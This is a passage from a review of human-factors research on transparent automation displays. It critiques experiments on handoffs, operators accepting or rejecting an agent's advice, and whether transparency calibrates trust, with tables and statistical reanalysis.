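Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparent displays raised workload, while opaque displays gave better comprehension and projection. They also conclude that trust varied with the handoff method, not with transparency. They rank opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the best combination and transparent displays with forced handoffs as the worst.

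### What the individual measures show

The averages for individual measures support only part of this. Vogl and colleagues reversed some scores so that higher numbers always meant more workload or more trust. The table shows those scores in their original direction, so a higher performance score means better performance.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
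|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA workload rating, out of 100 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for monitoring lights | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Share of gaze on fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Aviators did not report more workload with the transparent display (*p* = .765 for the NASA ratings). Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the monitoring of lights differed significantly between displays. The averages for both were better with the transparent display, although Vogl and colleagues describe them as worse.

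Comprehension was better with opaque displays, averaging 0.78 against 0.70 with transparent ones. But projection was much better with transparent displays, at 0.63 against 0.29, and was highest in the condition that Vogl and colleagues rank last. The effect on projection was also larger (η² = .62, compared with .35 for comprehension).

A mistake about signs probably explains the contradiction. The composites come from principal components analysis, which replaces correlated measures with a few weighted sums. The direction of each sum is arbitrary, since multiplying it by −1 fits the data equally well, so the analyst has to check which end means "more awareness". In a follow-up analysis of what distinguished the two displays, projection had a negative weight and opaque displays scored higher. Other things being equal, this means opaque displays were associated with worse projection, as the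 averages also show.

The size of the projection effect is also doubtful. In the opaque, forced condition, the mean was 0.21 and the standard deviation 0.41, which would result if five of the 24 aviators scored 1 and the other 19 scored 0. The standard deviations in the other conditions were much smaller, from 0.14 to 0.24, so the projection questions may not have been equivalent. For voluntary handoffs alone, the transparent display's advantage is 18 points instead of 34.

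Neither the display nor the handoff method had a significant effect on any of SART's three ratings, although comprehension and projection scores on SAGAT changed substantially.

### Whether the extra panel cost anything

The best evidence of a drawback to the transparent display comes from the eye tracker. Aviators looked at the display's extra panel and returned their gaze to the tracking and fuel tasks less often. The average revisit rate fell from about 3.6 to 2.9 for tracking and from 2.4 to 2.1 for fuel.

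Their scores on those two tasks did not get significantly worse, so the loss of attention may not have mattered in a ten-minute session. It might matter more in an aircraft, where there is more to watch. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that people operating uncrewed vehicles on an inspection task lost about 20 per cent of their awareness as workload rose. A display meant to improve awareness could therefore cancel out its own benefit if it adds enough work.

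Besides giving explanations, the panel also differed from the opaque display in that it took up space, moved, and let aviators adjust the software. To find out whether explanations themselves distract people, researchers would need to compare the panel with one of the same size that showed something irrelevant, and keep the adjustable settings the same in both conditions.

The panel explained why the software would move a job, not how well it was doing that job. This could help an aviator anticipate a handoff, but it gave her little reason to change how much she trusted the software's tracking. None of the sample SAGAT questions that Vogl and colleagues give is about what the software will do next. Their example of a projection question, how many seconds remain until the next workload prompt, is about the experiment's timetable.

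### Voluntary and forced handoffs

The handoff method had a clearer effect. Comprehension averaged 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones, and scores on the radio task rose from 44 to 69. Vogl and colleagues argue that aviators can prepare for a handoff they control, but after a forced one they have to work out what has changed.

The questions may have exaggerated this benefit. One sample comprehension question asks which tasks were automated during the previous round. An aviator who made the handoffs herself can answer by remembering what she did, which is useful but doesn't show that she understands why the software acts. Perception was also slightly worse with voluntary handoffs, at 0.56 against 0.64.

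TOAST trust scores did not differ significantly with either factor. The only trust measure that did was the share of time aviators spent looking at the fuel task while the software was running it, which Vogl and colleagues interpreted as a sign of distrust. This share averaged 26 per cent with forced handoffs and 13 per cent with voluntary ones.

Distrust is one explanation. Another is that an aviator has good reason to monitor the fuel tanks if the software can return the fuel task at any moment without asking. With voluntary handoffs, she could also choose which tasks to give up and when, and would naturally pick times when those tasks did not need watching. The aviators might have looked at different things in the two conditions even if they trusted the software equally in both.

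The study also does not show that transparency has no effect on trust. The result of *p* = .098 means that, if the display made no difference, an effect at least as large as the one observed would occur about one time in ten. With 24 people, this design has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. The observed effect was about 0.35, and a real effect of that size would usually go undetected.

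### Hiding the reasons by default

Vogl and colleagues advise designers of Army aircraft to use opaque displays by default and let the crew consent to each handoff. They would reserve forced handoffs for emergencies, with a clear justification and a quick way for the crew to take back control. They would provide explanations in training, in quieter phases of flight, or on request.

This experiment reasonably supports the advice about consent, at least for crews who have time to consent. It gives much less support to the advice to hide the panel, because projection and multitasking were better with the panel and workload ratings were the same. Hiding the panel might still be right for a helicopter flying low in poor visibility, but the argument for that depends on the general problem of divided attention and on findings such as the navigators' slower comprehension.

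Showing reasons on demand is an appealing compromise, but the experiment did not test it, because the panel was either always visible or never visible. The operator would have to realise that she needs an explanation. If the software is about to do something she does not expect, she may not ask, because she thinks she already knows what it will do. A designer could reduce this risk by having the display announce changes of plan in a few words and show the reasons only when she presses a button. Testing this design would require a third condition and a question at each freeze about what the software will do next.

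## Experiments in which operators accept or reject an agent's advice

To test whether a display helps people rely on an agent only when they should, researchers usually have them choose between two plans. For each mission with uncrewed vehicles, the agent recommends Plan A and offers Plan B as the alternative. The participant accepts Plan A or chooses Plan B, then moves on to the next mission. The agent's recommendations are wrong a quarter of the time in some experiments and a third of the time in others. Because the experimenter knows which plan is better, she can score each choice and compare displays that reveal more or less about the basis for the recommendation.

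### Reasons and uncertainty for a team of vehicles

Most later experiments build on *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Before each mission, participants received four intelligence messages, two of them relevant. They then chose between the agent's two plans, considering what the commander wanted. The display showed the plans alone, with reasons, or with reasons and uncertainty.

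Bhaskara gives the rates from which the table is compiled. The bottom row is a rough calculation from the group averages.

| | Plans only | With reasons | With reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*), approximate | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Giving participants reasons for the advice raised correct acceptance by 11 percentage points and correct rejection by 12, so they became better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more willing to accept it. Uncertainty information added 14 points to correct rejection but two to correct acceptance, which was not a significant change. Measuring only correct acceptance would have missed most of the benefit of uncertainty information.

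The fuller displays did not slow people down or raise their workload ratings. Trust changed less than behaviour did. Participants used a version of the Jian scale to rate their trust in the agent's analysis of information and in its choice of plan separately. Ratings of its analysis were similar with all three displays. Ratings of its choices were higher with the fullest display than with the plans alone, but adding only the reasons made no significant difference. The display did not change how good the agent's choices were, so the extra trust is an improvement only if people would otherwise have trusted the agent too little.

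*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), which covers the robot mule and an interface for managing several vehicles, concludes that participants calibrated their trust better as transparency increased. Mercado's results support this if calibration means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, as Bhaskara uses the term. The results do not show that any participant's trust rating came closer to the agent's actual reliability.

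*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used a similar agent in a task where participants defended a base. In an earlier report from Stowers's team, people accepted correct advice most often when the display included reasons, predictions and uncertainty, and least often when it gave reasons alone. They also rated the fullest display as the least usable. That report gave no significance tests for either result, so the differences may be due to chance.

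Army researchers did not always find that trust rose with the amount of information displayed. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reported that adding information about uncertainty did not increase trust further. This is consistent with the SAT model, whose designers did not expect more transparency to mean more trust.

### A convoy and a time stamp

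*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which more information made decisions worse. Sixty people aged 18 to 32, recruited through the University of Central Florida, each guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town on three half-hour missions. The team excluded three others who fell asleep. Six times per mission, the agent recommended leaving the planned route because of a possible hazard, marked by an icon on the map. Command also sent text messages, which twice per mission showed that the hazard had cleared, so the participant should have kept to the planned route. Meanwhile, participants had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from command.

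Twenty people saw only the recommendation, twenty also saw the reason, and twenty saw the reason and the age of the report behind it.

| Average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and time of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right advice rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Trust rating, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

People given no reasons accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations. Those given reasons accepted about a fifth, and those given reasons and the time stamp accepted 44 per cent. All three groups rejected right advice about equally often, so the reasons did not simply make people more sceptical. By the same rough calculation as before, sensitivity was 1.4 without reasons, 2.2 with reasons and 1.7 with both reasons and the time stamp.

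The group that relied on the agent best gave it the lowest trust ratings. These were significantly lower than the ratings from the group with the time stamp, but not significantly lower than those from the group without reasons. The group with the best reliance also found the system less usable than either of the other groups did. A designer who asked people which display they liked would therefore have rejected the one that led to the best reliance. The lower trust rating may also be more accurate, since the agent was wrong a third of the time.

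Wright and colleagues had predicted that too much information would overload participants, and they partly attributed the result to overload. But neither the workload questionnaire nor the eye tracker showed a higher workload with the time stamp. Participants who saw it reported somewhat less time pressure and frustration, and they did better than the reasons-only group on questions about the convoy's surroundings. They also had time to read, because the simulation paused once they acknowledged a recommendation.

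The team's other explanation, that the time stamp was ambiguous, fits better. Adding a sentence on what a report's age implies would help to test it. Alternatively, the time stamp may have made the message look better sourced. The size of the increase in wrong acceptances is also uncertain, because each group had 20 people. The 95 per cent intervals are 0.5 to 1.7 wrong acceptances with reasons alone and 1.6 to 3.7 with the time stamp.

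In a second experiment, participants could also see possible hazards on the alternative route. Reasons then had little effect on how often people accepted wrong advice, perhaps because the map already showed most of what they needed. The time stamp again seemed to lower performance, and people decided faster with it.

### The Western Australian task

Each participant in Mercado's and Wright's experiments saw few wrong recommendations. Researchers at the University of Western Australia, working with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, have since run larger experiments on one basic task.

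The participant has to pick the better of two vehicles for a mission. Each vehicle has scores for how long it will take, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it will use. The display shows how much each score counts. Map symbols show conditions such as rain, some of which lie on a vehicle's path and change its scores.

Suppose time counts for 80 per cent. An aircraft would arrive in 12 minutes and a boat in 15, but rain on the aircraft's path will add five minutes, so the boat is the better choice. If the agent overlooks the rain, it will recommend the aircraft. With low transparency, the operator sees the recommendation and which scores the agent weights most heavily. With high transparency, she also sees a chart of the scores the agent calculated, with a symbol for every condition it considered. The aircraft's bar would read 12 with no rain symbol above it, so she could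 catch the error by comparing the chart with the map, which still shows the rain.

The operator has to both spot the agent's mistakes and work out whether they matter, because in some trials a mistake does not affect which vehicle is better.

Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, varied the money at stake in each decision and gave participants a calculator for checking the advice. When more was at stake, people rejected more of the wrong advice, checked more often and reported a higher workload. Transparency did not make their decisions more accurate, but it reduced checking and removed the extra time they otherwise took over risky decisions.

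Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit, which is fair as long as accuracy holds up, because the chart showed some of what operators would otherwise have calculated. But the operator is now using the agent's own arithmetic to check the agent. If that arithmetic is wrong in a way the chart does not reveal, she has given up her independent check.

### More right advice accepted, no more wrong advice rejected

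In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore (2024) and colleagues had 131 undergraduates make 200 choices each, half with low transparency and half with high. They had up to 25 seconds per choice, and learned afterwards whether they and the agent had been right. The agent was right 75 per cent of the time. These are the averages for the 64 participants who received no information about the agent's confidence:

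| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

High transparency raised sensitivity, but only because people accepted more of the right advice, which reduced disuse. Misuse did not change, and people still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice.

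The paper also reports a stronger bias towards agreeing with the agent, but operators accepted no more wrong advice than before. The measured bias grew because right advice looked sounder to them, which moved the midpoint from which bias is measured and made their cut-off count as more lenient.

The participants had first practised 20 missions without advice, getting 84 per cent right and taking 14 seconds on average. With advice, they were right in about 82 per cent of missions using the low-transparency display and about 87 per cent using the high-transparency display. The comparison is rough because people were still learning during practice, but the advice seems mainly to have saved them two seconds with the low-transparency display, and to have made them noticeably more accurate only with the high-transparency display.

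Trust ratings rose with transparency, although the agent was equally reliable in both conditions and all participants had been warned that it made mistakes. Both ratings were below the middle of the scale, which may be reasonable for an agent that is no more accurate than the person it advises.

According to the paper's summary of earlier work on uncrewed vehicles, several experiments found the same pattern: higher transparency raised people's sensitivity, mostly because they accepted more of the right advice. In one 2021 experiment, however, higher transparency made people reject less of the wrong advice and lowered their sensitivity.

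### When the agent states its confidence

The other 67 participants in Tatasciore's experiment also saw whether the agent was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned in training that "highly" meant 90 per cent and "somewhat" meant 60 per cent. The labels were accurate. In every 100 missions, each label appeared 50 times, and the advice was right in 45 of the highly confident cases and 30 of the somewhat confident ones.

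The participants clearly used the labels. They accepted 91 per cent of the agent's right advice when it was labelled highly confident and 87 per cent when it was labelled somewhat confident. They rejected 64 per cent of its wrong advice under the first label and 74 per cent under the second. But they could tell right advice from wrong about equally well under both labels. Averaged over all missions, people with the labels did no better on any measure than people without them, and their trust in the agent was not significantly higher.

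Tatasciore explains this result by saying that the two kinds of mission roughly cancelled out. Signal detection theory suggests that the labels also could not have improved accuracy much. Without labels, an operator with a sensitivity of 2, about what participants achieved, would be right 87.3 per cent of the time if she always set her cut-off to produce the most right decisions. With labels, she could accept nearly everything marked "highly confident" and be choosier about the rest, which would raise her accuracy to 88.8 per cent. Participants could expect less than this gain of 1.5 percentage points because they did not become nearly lenient enough when the agent was highly confident.

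Confidence displays are more useful when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong. Tatasciore describes a 2006 experiment in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. The system was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent when it was low. Pilots who saw its current confidence were less likely to follow bad advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Some said they always went against the system when its confidence was low. This rule is sensible at 25 per cent accuracy, although it means rejecting the good advice too. It would do harm with an agent that is still right 60 per cent of the time when it is least confident.

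The format of the confidence information seems to matter less. In two experiments where people judged whether an image had more blue or more orange dots, they did no better when the aid gave a numerical rating, odds or a percentage. Graded alarms, which distinguish "potentially too high" from "too high", have helped people in other experiments, but those participants were also doing a second task. The agent's own estimate may be more useful to operators who have no time to check its advice than to those who have 25 seconds to look at the map and nothing else to do.

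Tatasciore's team had hoped that low-confidence labels would prompt people to study the chart, so that the labels and the transparent display would work better together. They found no sign of this. People took longer over lower-confidence advice, but they became more reluctant to accept it and no better at judging it.

### Warning people whose trust is wrong

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested feedback on trust as a more direct remedy. Participants did the uncrewed-vehicle task with low and with high transparency, and one group also received this feedback. If their trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the information on the display carefully.

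The messages did not help people use the advice more accurately or strengthen the effect of transparency. Transparency improved accuracy, sped up decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. As in the confidence experiment, accuracy may have improved because people accepted more correct advice, not because they caught more errors.

Such a message might fail because it tells an operator that she has been relying on the agent too much or too little, but not whether the current recommendation is right. If she did not think to check whether the rain symbol was missing, looking at the same chart for longer may not help. Participants may also have already been checking as carefully as they were willing to. An experiment could test whether the problem is attention or knowledge by using a message that names the likely fault, such as "The agent often overlooks rain".

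In two studies by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants used an agent's advice no more accurately when they could choose the display's level of transparency than when it was fixed at either level. Given the choice, they picked the higher level for 41 per cent of missions. They picked it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when it was risky.

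Vogl and colleagues propose showing the agent's reasons on request. People in these studies asked more often when a problem looked hard, which would not help them when the agent was wrong about a problem that looked easy.

The fixed high-transparency display sped up decisions in these two studies but did not improve accuracy. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore pooled all their experiments on this task and found that higher transparency improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust across the series. The accuracy benefit appears to be real but small enough that a single study may not detect it.

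### Instructions and live displays in a collision task

An operator can also learn how an agent works before using it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Rebecca Pharmer, Christopher Wickens and Benjamin Clegg had people avoid collisions in a simplified ship simulation, with advice from an imperfect aid.

In the first experiment, some participants learned from the instructions which features of the situation the aid used to reach its recommendations. These participants followed its advice more often and performed better. In the second experiment, showing the aid's estimate of its confidence beside each recommendation during the task brought no benefit.

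The two experiments differed in what people learned as well as when they learned it, so they don't establish that transparency belongs in training rather than on the screen. The instructions explained how the aid worked, while the live display gave only its confidence, which did not help Tatasciore's participants either. To separate the effects of timing and content, a researcher would have to put the explanation on the screen for one group and in the instructions for another.

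The first result may also reflect more acceptance of the aid's advice in general, and not a better eye for its mistakes.

In the second experiment, participants trusted the aid less and followed it less on harder problems, which was sensible because the aid was less reliable on those problems. Across participants, however, the correlation between trusting the aid and following it was fairly low in both experiments.

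### What a reason can be checked against

Seeing the agent's reasons helped people reject wrong advice in Mercado's and Wright's experiments, but not in Tatasciore's. The most likely explanation is that operators can use a reason to spot an error when they can compare it with something the agent missed.

In the convoy task, the agent recommended a detour because of fog, but command had reported that the fog was gone. A participant who saw only the recommendation had to remember which hazard it might be about and what command had said. A participant who also saw the agent's reason knew that the hazard was fog, and therefore which message mattered. Mercado's participants were in a similar position. Because the information behind the agent's recommendations was always accurate, they could accept the reasons as given and weigh them against the messages and the commander's wishes.

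In the Western Australian task, the agent's mistakes carry over into its explanation. If the agent fails to account for rain, its chart leaves out the rain too. The operator can find the error by checking the map, but only if she notices that a symbol is missing or a number is wrong. If she only compares the bars, the chart will support the recommendation whether or not it is right. This would explain why people accepted right advice more often and decided faster, but accepted wrong advice as often as before.

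*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) provides some evidence that people read such displays less critically when they also have a recommendation. Participants choosing vehicles were given no, some or a lot of additional information, with or without a recommendation. Both the information and the recommendations were sometimes wrong. Recommendations made people faster and more accurate overall, but worse at telling whether the displayed information was accurate.

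In that experiment, additional information made people without a recommendation faster and more trusting, but it significantly improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it. This also complicates the explanation that the information helps by letting people work out the answer, since it should then have made people without a recommendation more accurate too. Perhaps they found the answer from the basic scores anyway, and the extra information was useful mainly for deciding whether to agree with a recommendation.

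Operators also have to expect errors before they will look for them. Tatasciore describes an earlier experiment in which researchers told participants before each block of missions how reliable the agent would be. High transparency helped people reject wrong advice when the agent was less reliable, but made no difference to how much wrong advice they accepted when it was more reliable. This is discouraging for systems that are rarely wrong, because operators will benefit less from explanations as the agent improves.

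The experiments differ in other ways that might account for the results. Tatasciore's participants already rejected 72 per cent of wrong advice with the plainer display, compared with 55 per cent in Mercado's experiment and 46 per cent in Wright's, so they had less room to improve. They also had far more practice and found out after every mission whether they had been right. A direct test would keep the Western Australian task and vary only the source of the error. In half of the wrong recommendations the agent would miscalculate, as it does now. In the other half its chart would be correct for the information it had, but a message it had not received would make the other vehicle the better choice. If the explanation is right, high transparency should raise correct rejections mostly when the error comes from the missing message.

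## Can experiments show that transparency calibrates trust?

Most experiments on transparent displays are small, and their results differ. Reviews that combine them reach different conclusions about how much transparency helps, and none shows that transparency calibrates trust. To show that, researchers have to vary the agent's reliability as well as the display, and few do.

### What the reviews found

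*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 experiments but did not cover trust. It found a general trend in favour of transparency, which seemed to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task, the kind of agent and how well designers had built the information into the main display.

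A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens showed that transparency calibrates trust. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a master's thesis by Short (2026), gives the meta-analysis's main results as effect sizes. By the usual convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Effect of more transparency on | Overall | Routine tasks | When automation fails |
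|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency raised trust and dependence most when the automation was failing, which is when people should depend on it least. Yet people also made fewer errors in those conditions. Perhaps the results for trust, dependence and errors come from different experiments, or perhaps people depended more on the parts of the system that still worked.

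The evidence on errors during failures is also limited. If the overall figures are weighted averages of the other two columns, failures made up about a third of the weight for dependence, less than a quarter for trust and only about a twentieth for errors. The large drop in errors therefore comes almost entirely from routine tasks.

Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pooled ten experiments on task performance and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. According to the abstract of a talk for TorCHI, a Toronto human–computer interaction group, results were contradictory even in similar contexts. In Rajabiyazdi's own experiment with 24 chemical engineering students, showing a learned model's reasons had no detectable benefit for reliance, trust, performance or workload.

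Ten experiments could easily miss a real benefit. Suppose the true average effect is 0.3, and it varies from system to system with a standard deviation of 0.5. If each experiment measures its own effect with a standard error of 0.3, the average of ten has a standard error of

√((0.5² + 0.3²)/10) ≈ 0.18.

The pooled estimate would then fall short of statistical significance about six times in ten. The variation between systems also matters to a designer because, with these numbers, transparency would make performance worse in 27 per cent of systems, even though it helps on average.

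### Why the reviews disagree

The reviews covered different experiments. Rajabiyazdi counts 81 studies in the meta-analysis by Sargent's team, but found only 46 experiments that met stricter conditions. The conditions included random assignment, a task with some uncertainty and vulnerability, and displays that differed in what they disclosed about the automation. Some of the 46 left out data needed for pooling.

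The two meta-analyses also combined different outcomes. Of the 46 experiments Rajabiyazdi reviewed, 38 measured trust and 30 measured task performance, but by 2023 Rajabiyazdi had pooled only the performance results. The meta-analyses therefore conflict only on performance, and Rajabiyazdi's result is not evidence that transparency leaves trust unchanged.

The definition of transparency may matter most. Sargent's team counted explanations of how a system works, statements of its confidence and displays of its raw data as transparency. These can have different effects, so an average over all of them depends on how many of each kind the reviewers found. In Tatasciore's experiment, a chart of the agent's calculations helped people but confidence labels did not. Rajabiyazdi's grouping by the amount of information added makes the comparison fairer but leaves few experiments in each group. Van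 de Merwe's team grouped experiments by what participants had to do.

Experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published, which would make all the reviews too favourable. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for this bias.

Better pooling of results could settle the disagreement about performance, but not whether transparency calibrates trust, because a rise in trust may be an improvement or a mistake.

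### Varying the display and the agent together

In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) had to decide which experiments were about calibration. They excluded those that compared trust with and without an explanation but did not establish how capable the system was, because nobody can judge from such an experiment whether the extra trust is appropriate. Their search found more than 1,000 papers, of which 96 met all their criteria.

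Suppose researchers test three displays for the same kind of agent. Some participants work with an agent that is right 60 per cent of the time and others with one that is right 90 per cent of the time. Afterwards, the participants rate their trust from 0 to 100.

| Display | Trust in the 60% agent | Trust in the 90% agent | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 60 | 65 | 62.5 | 5 |
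| Transparent A | 75 | 80 | 77.5 | 5 |
| Transparent B | 55 | 85 | 70 | 30 |

Display A raises trust in both the good agent and the bad one by 15 points. The gap in trust between them stays the same, so the resolution of trust does not improve. Display B raises trust in the good agent by 20 points and lowers trust in the bad one by 5.

In an experiment with only the 90 per cent agent, the trust ratings would be 65, 80 and 85, and both transparent displays would look successful. With only the 60 per cent agent, the ratings would be 60, 75 and 55, and a researcher might report that A builds trust and B damages it. A would come out best in a meta-analysis of trust ratings because it has the highest average.

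Suppose the ratings are in the same unit as reliability, so that 75 means a participant expects the agent to be right 75 per cent of the time. With the opaque display, trust is correct for the bad agent and 25 points too low for the good one. With display A, it is 15 points too high for the bad agent and 10 points too low for the good one. The average error is 12.5 points with both displays, because display A reduces undertrust in the good agent but adds as much overtrust in the bad one. With display B, the average error is 5 points.

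Better resolution therefore appears in the data as an interaction, meaning that the effect of the display depends on the agent's reliability. Subtracting one difference from the other gives the size of this interaction, which is (85 − 55) − (65 − 60) = 25 for display B and 0 for display A.

But a large interaction does not guarantee good calibration. If a display produced trust ratings of 20 and 95, the interaction would be 70, but people would trust the weaker agent far less than they should. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a similar warning from researchers who measured how strongly trust responds to changes in reliability.

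Researchers often use weaker tests than this. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, the most common test is whether people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. The opaque display passes that test, with ratings of 65 and 60. Other researchers correlate trust with reliability, and the display with ratings of 20 and 95 would score very well on that measure. Eighteen of the 96 papers also measure how people relied on the system. This can reveal too much or too little reliance, but it may reflect workload instead of trust.

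Detecting an interaction also takes many participants. Suppose trust ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and an experiment compares two displays and two agents with *n* different people in each of the four groups. The standard error is 20/√*n* for the average effect of the display and 40/√*n* for the interaction. The experiment needs about 125 people in all for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point average effect, and about 500 for the same chance of detecting a 10-point interaction. Having each person use both displays would reduce these numbers, but few of the experiments on uncrewed vehicles have had close to this many participants.

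### The experiments that vary both

Short describes four earlier experiments that varied transparency and reliability together. Hussein and colleagues (2020) used a simulated task with uncrewed vehicles. Wright and colleagues (2020) had people monitor a team of soldiers on foot using automated advice. Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017) simulated coffee manufacturing. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff and colleagues, 2024) used uncrewed-vehicle missions.

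| Experiment | Reliability of the agent | How transparency changed the effect of reliability on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hussein and colleagues | 70% or 90% | No detectable change |
| Wright and colleagues | 67% or 100% | No detectable change |
| Kaltenbach and Dolgov | 65% or 95% | Made it stronger |
| Gegoff and colleagues | 65% or 90% | Made it weaker |

Only Kaltenbach and Dolgov found the interaction that better resolution would produce. Gegoff's team found the opposite interaction, in which people's trust depended less on the agent's reliability when transparency was higher. That is worse resolution by the standard of the invented example. Yet with more transparency, their participants also used the advice more accurately and rejected less of the good advice from an unreliable agent.

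The reasoning behind the experiment helps explain how both can be true. A transparent display should let an operator judge each recommendation on its merits, so she needs to rely less on the agent's past record. An agent that is right 65 per cent of the time is more useful to an operator who can spot its mistakes, so she may be right to trust it more even though its reliability is the same.

This is a problem for any experiment that asks for one rating of the agent as a whole. A researcher could instead ask participants before each decision how likely the recommendation is to be right, and then compare their answers for right and wrong advice. This would suit *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which treats calibration as expertise in predicting the automation's errors.

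Short's own experiments had students decide whether to close a school because of forecast snow. The forecasts led to the right decision 70 or 90 per cent of the time, and some came with the raw data behind them. In the first experiment, with 202 students in the analysis, trust before each decision followed reliability slightly more closely when students could see the data. Ratings taken after the outcome and at the end of each block did not show this difference. Students also made fewer correct decisions with the data than without it.

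The data could hardly have helped them catch mistakes, because in this experiment the data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. Each combination of display and reliability also had its own fixed list of ten forecasts, so the lists may explain some of the difference. In the second experiment, the forecasting system made calculation errors that the data could reveal. Across both experiments, Short saw a trend for transparency to help most when reliability was lower. One study in the survey by Wischnewski's team likewise found that explanations helped only with unreliable systems.

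### One measurement for two ideas

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, criticise researchers for measuring calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way while treating them as different things. Researchers typically vary how trustworthy a system is and measure how much people rely on it. Some interpret the number of times people follow the system's advice as a sign of calibrated trust, and others as a sign of appropriate reliance.

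Calibrating trust is meant to lead people to rely on agents appropriately. If a researcher uses the same count to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, the two will always agree and the experiment cannot disprove that claim. Vogl and colleagues did not fully separate the two in their experiment with Army aviators. They concluded that voluntary handoffs improve the calibration of trust, partly from how much the aviators used and watched the automation. The software also aimed for the same standard of performance in every condition, so the experiment did not test whether trust changed with the software's capability.

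Benk and Sokol also object that calibration assumes a known right answer and a stable standard for judging the system. In their example, a hiker asks an AI tool for a path, and it correctly recommends the shortest one. That path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and is hurt. Whether the hiker was right to trust the tool depends on what the hiker wanted from the path, and people often work out what they want only while deciding.

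The objection is much stronger for some military decisions than for others. A track on a Patriot display either is or isn't a missile, even if nobody knows which at the time. A commander choosing between a fast route and one that avoids a village has no correct answer to check her choice against, and seeing the agent's reasons may change her priorities. If an experimenter declares the fast route correct, the commander's score measures how closely her priorities match the experimenter's. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. Most experiments on transparency use such problems, but mission planners often face less well-defined ones.

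### From the laboratory to the field

None of the 96 papers in the 2023 survey reported a field study. Among the laboratory studies, 29 explicitly recruited students and eight recruited experts. The choice of participants could distort the results in either direction. Experts may notice errors that students miss, but one study in the survey found that experts were also less willing to rely on automation.

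Transparency may not help everyone, even among ordinary participants. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), it helped people with better control of their attention use automation more accurately, but it did not help people with poorer control. An operator who is tired or under fire may have less control of her attention than she had in the laboratory. Short also cites evidence that trust predicts dependence less well when workload is high, so calibrating an operator's trust might change her behaviour less when she is busy.

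Sessions are often too short for people to learn how reliable an agent is. In each block of Short's experiment, participants saw ten forecasts, one or three of which would lead them to the wrong decision. If errors occurred at random, a 70 per cent reliable system would make at most one error in ten forecasts about 15 per cent of the time, and a 90 per cent reliable system would make at least two about 26 per cent of the time. A participant who failed to tell the systems apart might have reasoned well from too little evidence.

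Longer sessions provide more wrong advice to study, but the agents that people are most likely to trust too much give the least of it. In 50 recommendations, an agent that is right 60 per cent of the time gives 20 wrong ones, while an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time gives five. If an operator accepts wrong advice from both agents at the same underlying rate, the estimate of that rate has twice the standard error for the better agent. Researchers need both estimates to find out whether transparency reduces misuse of reliable agents.

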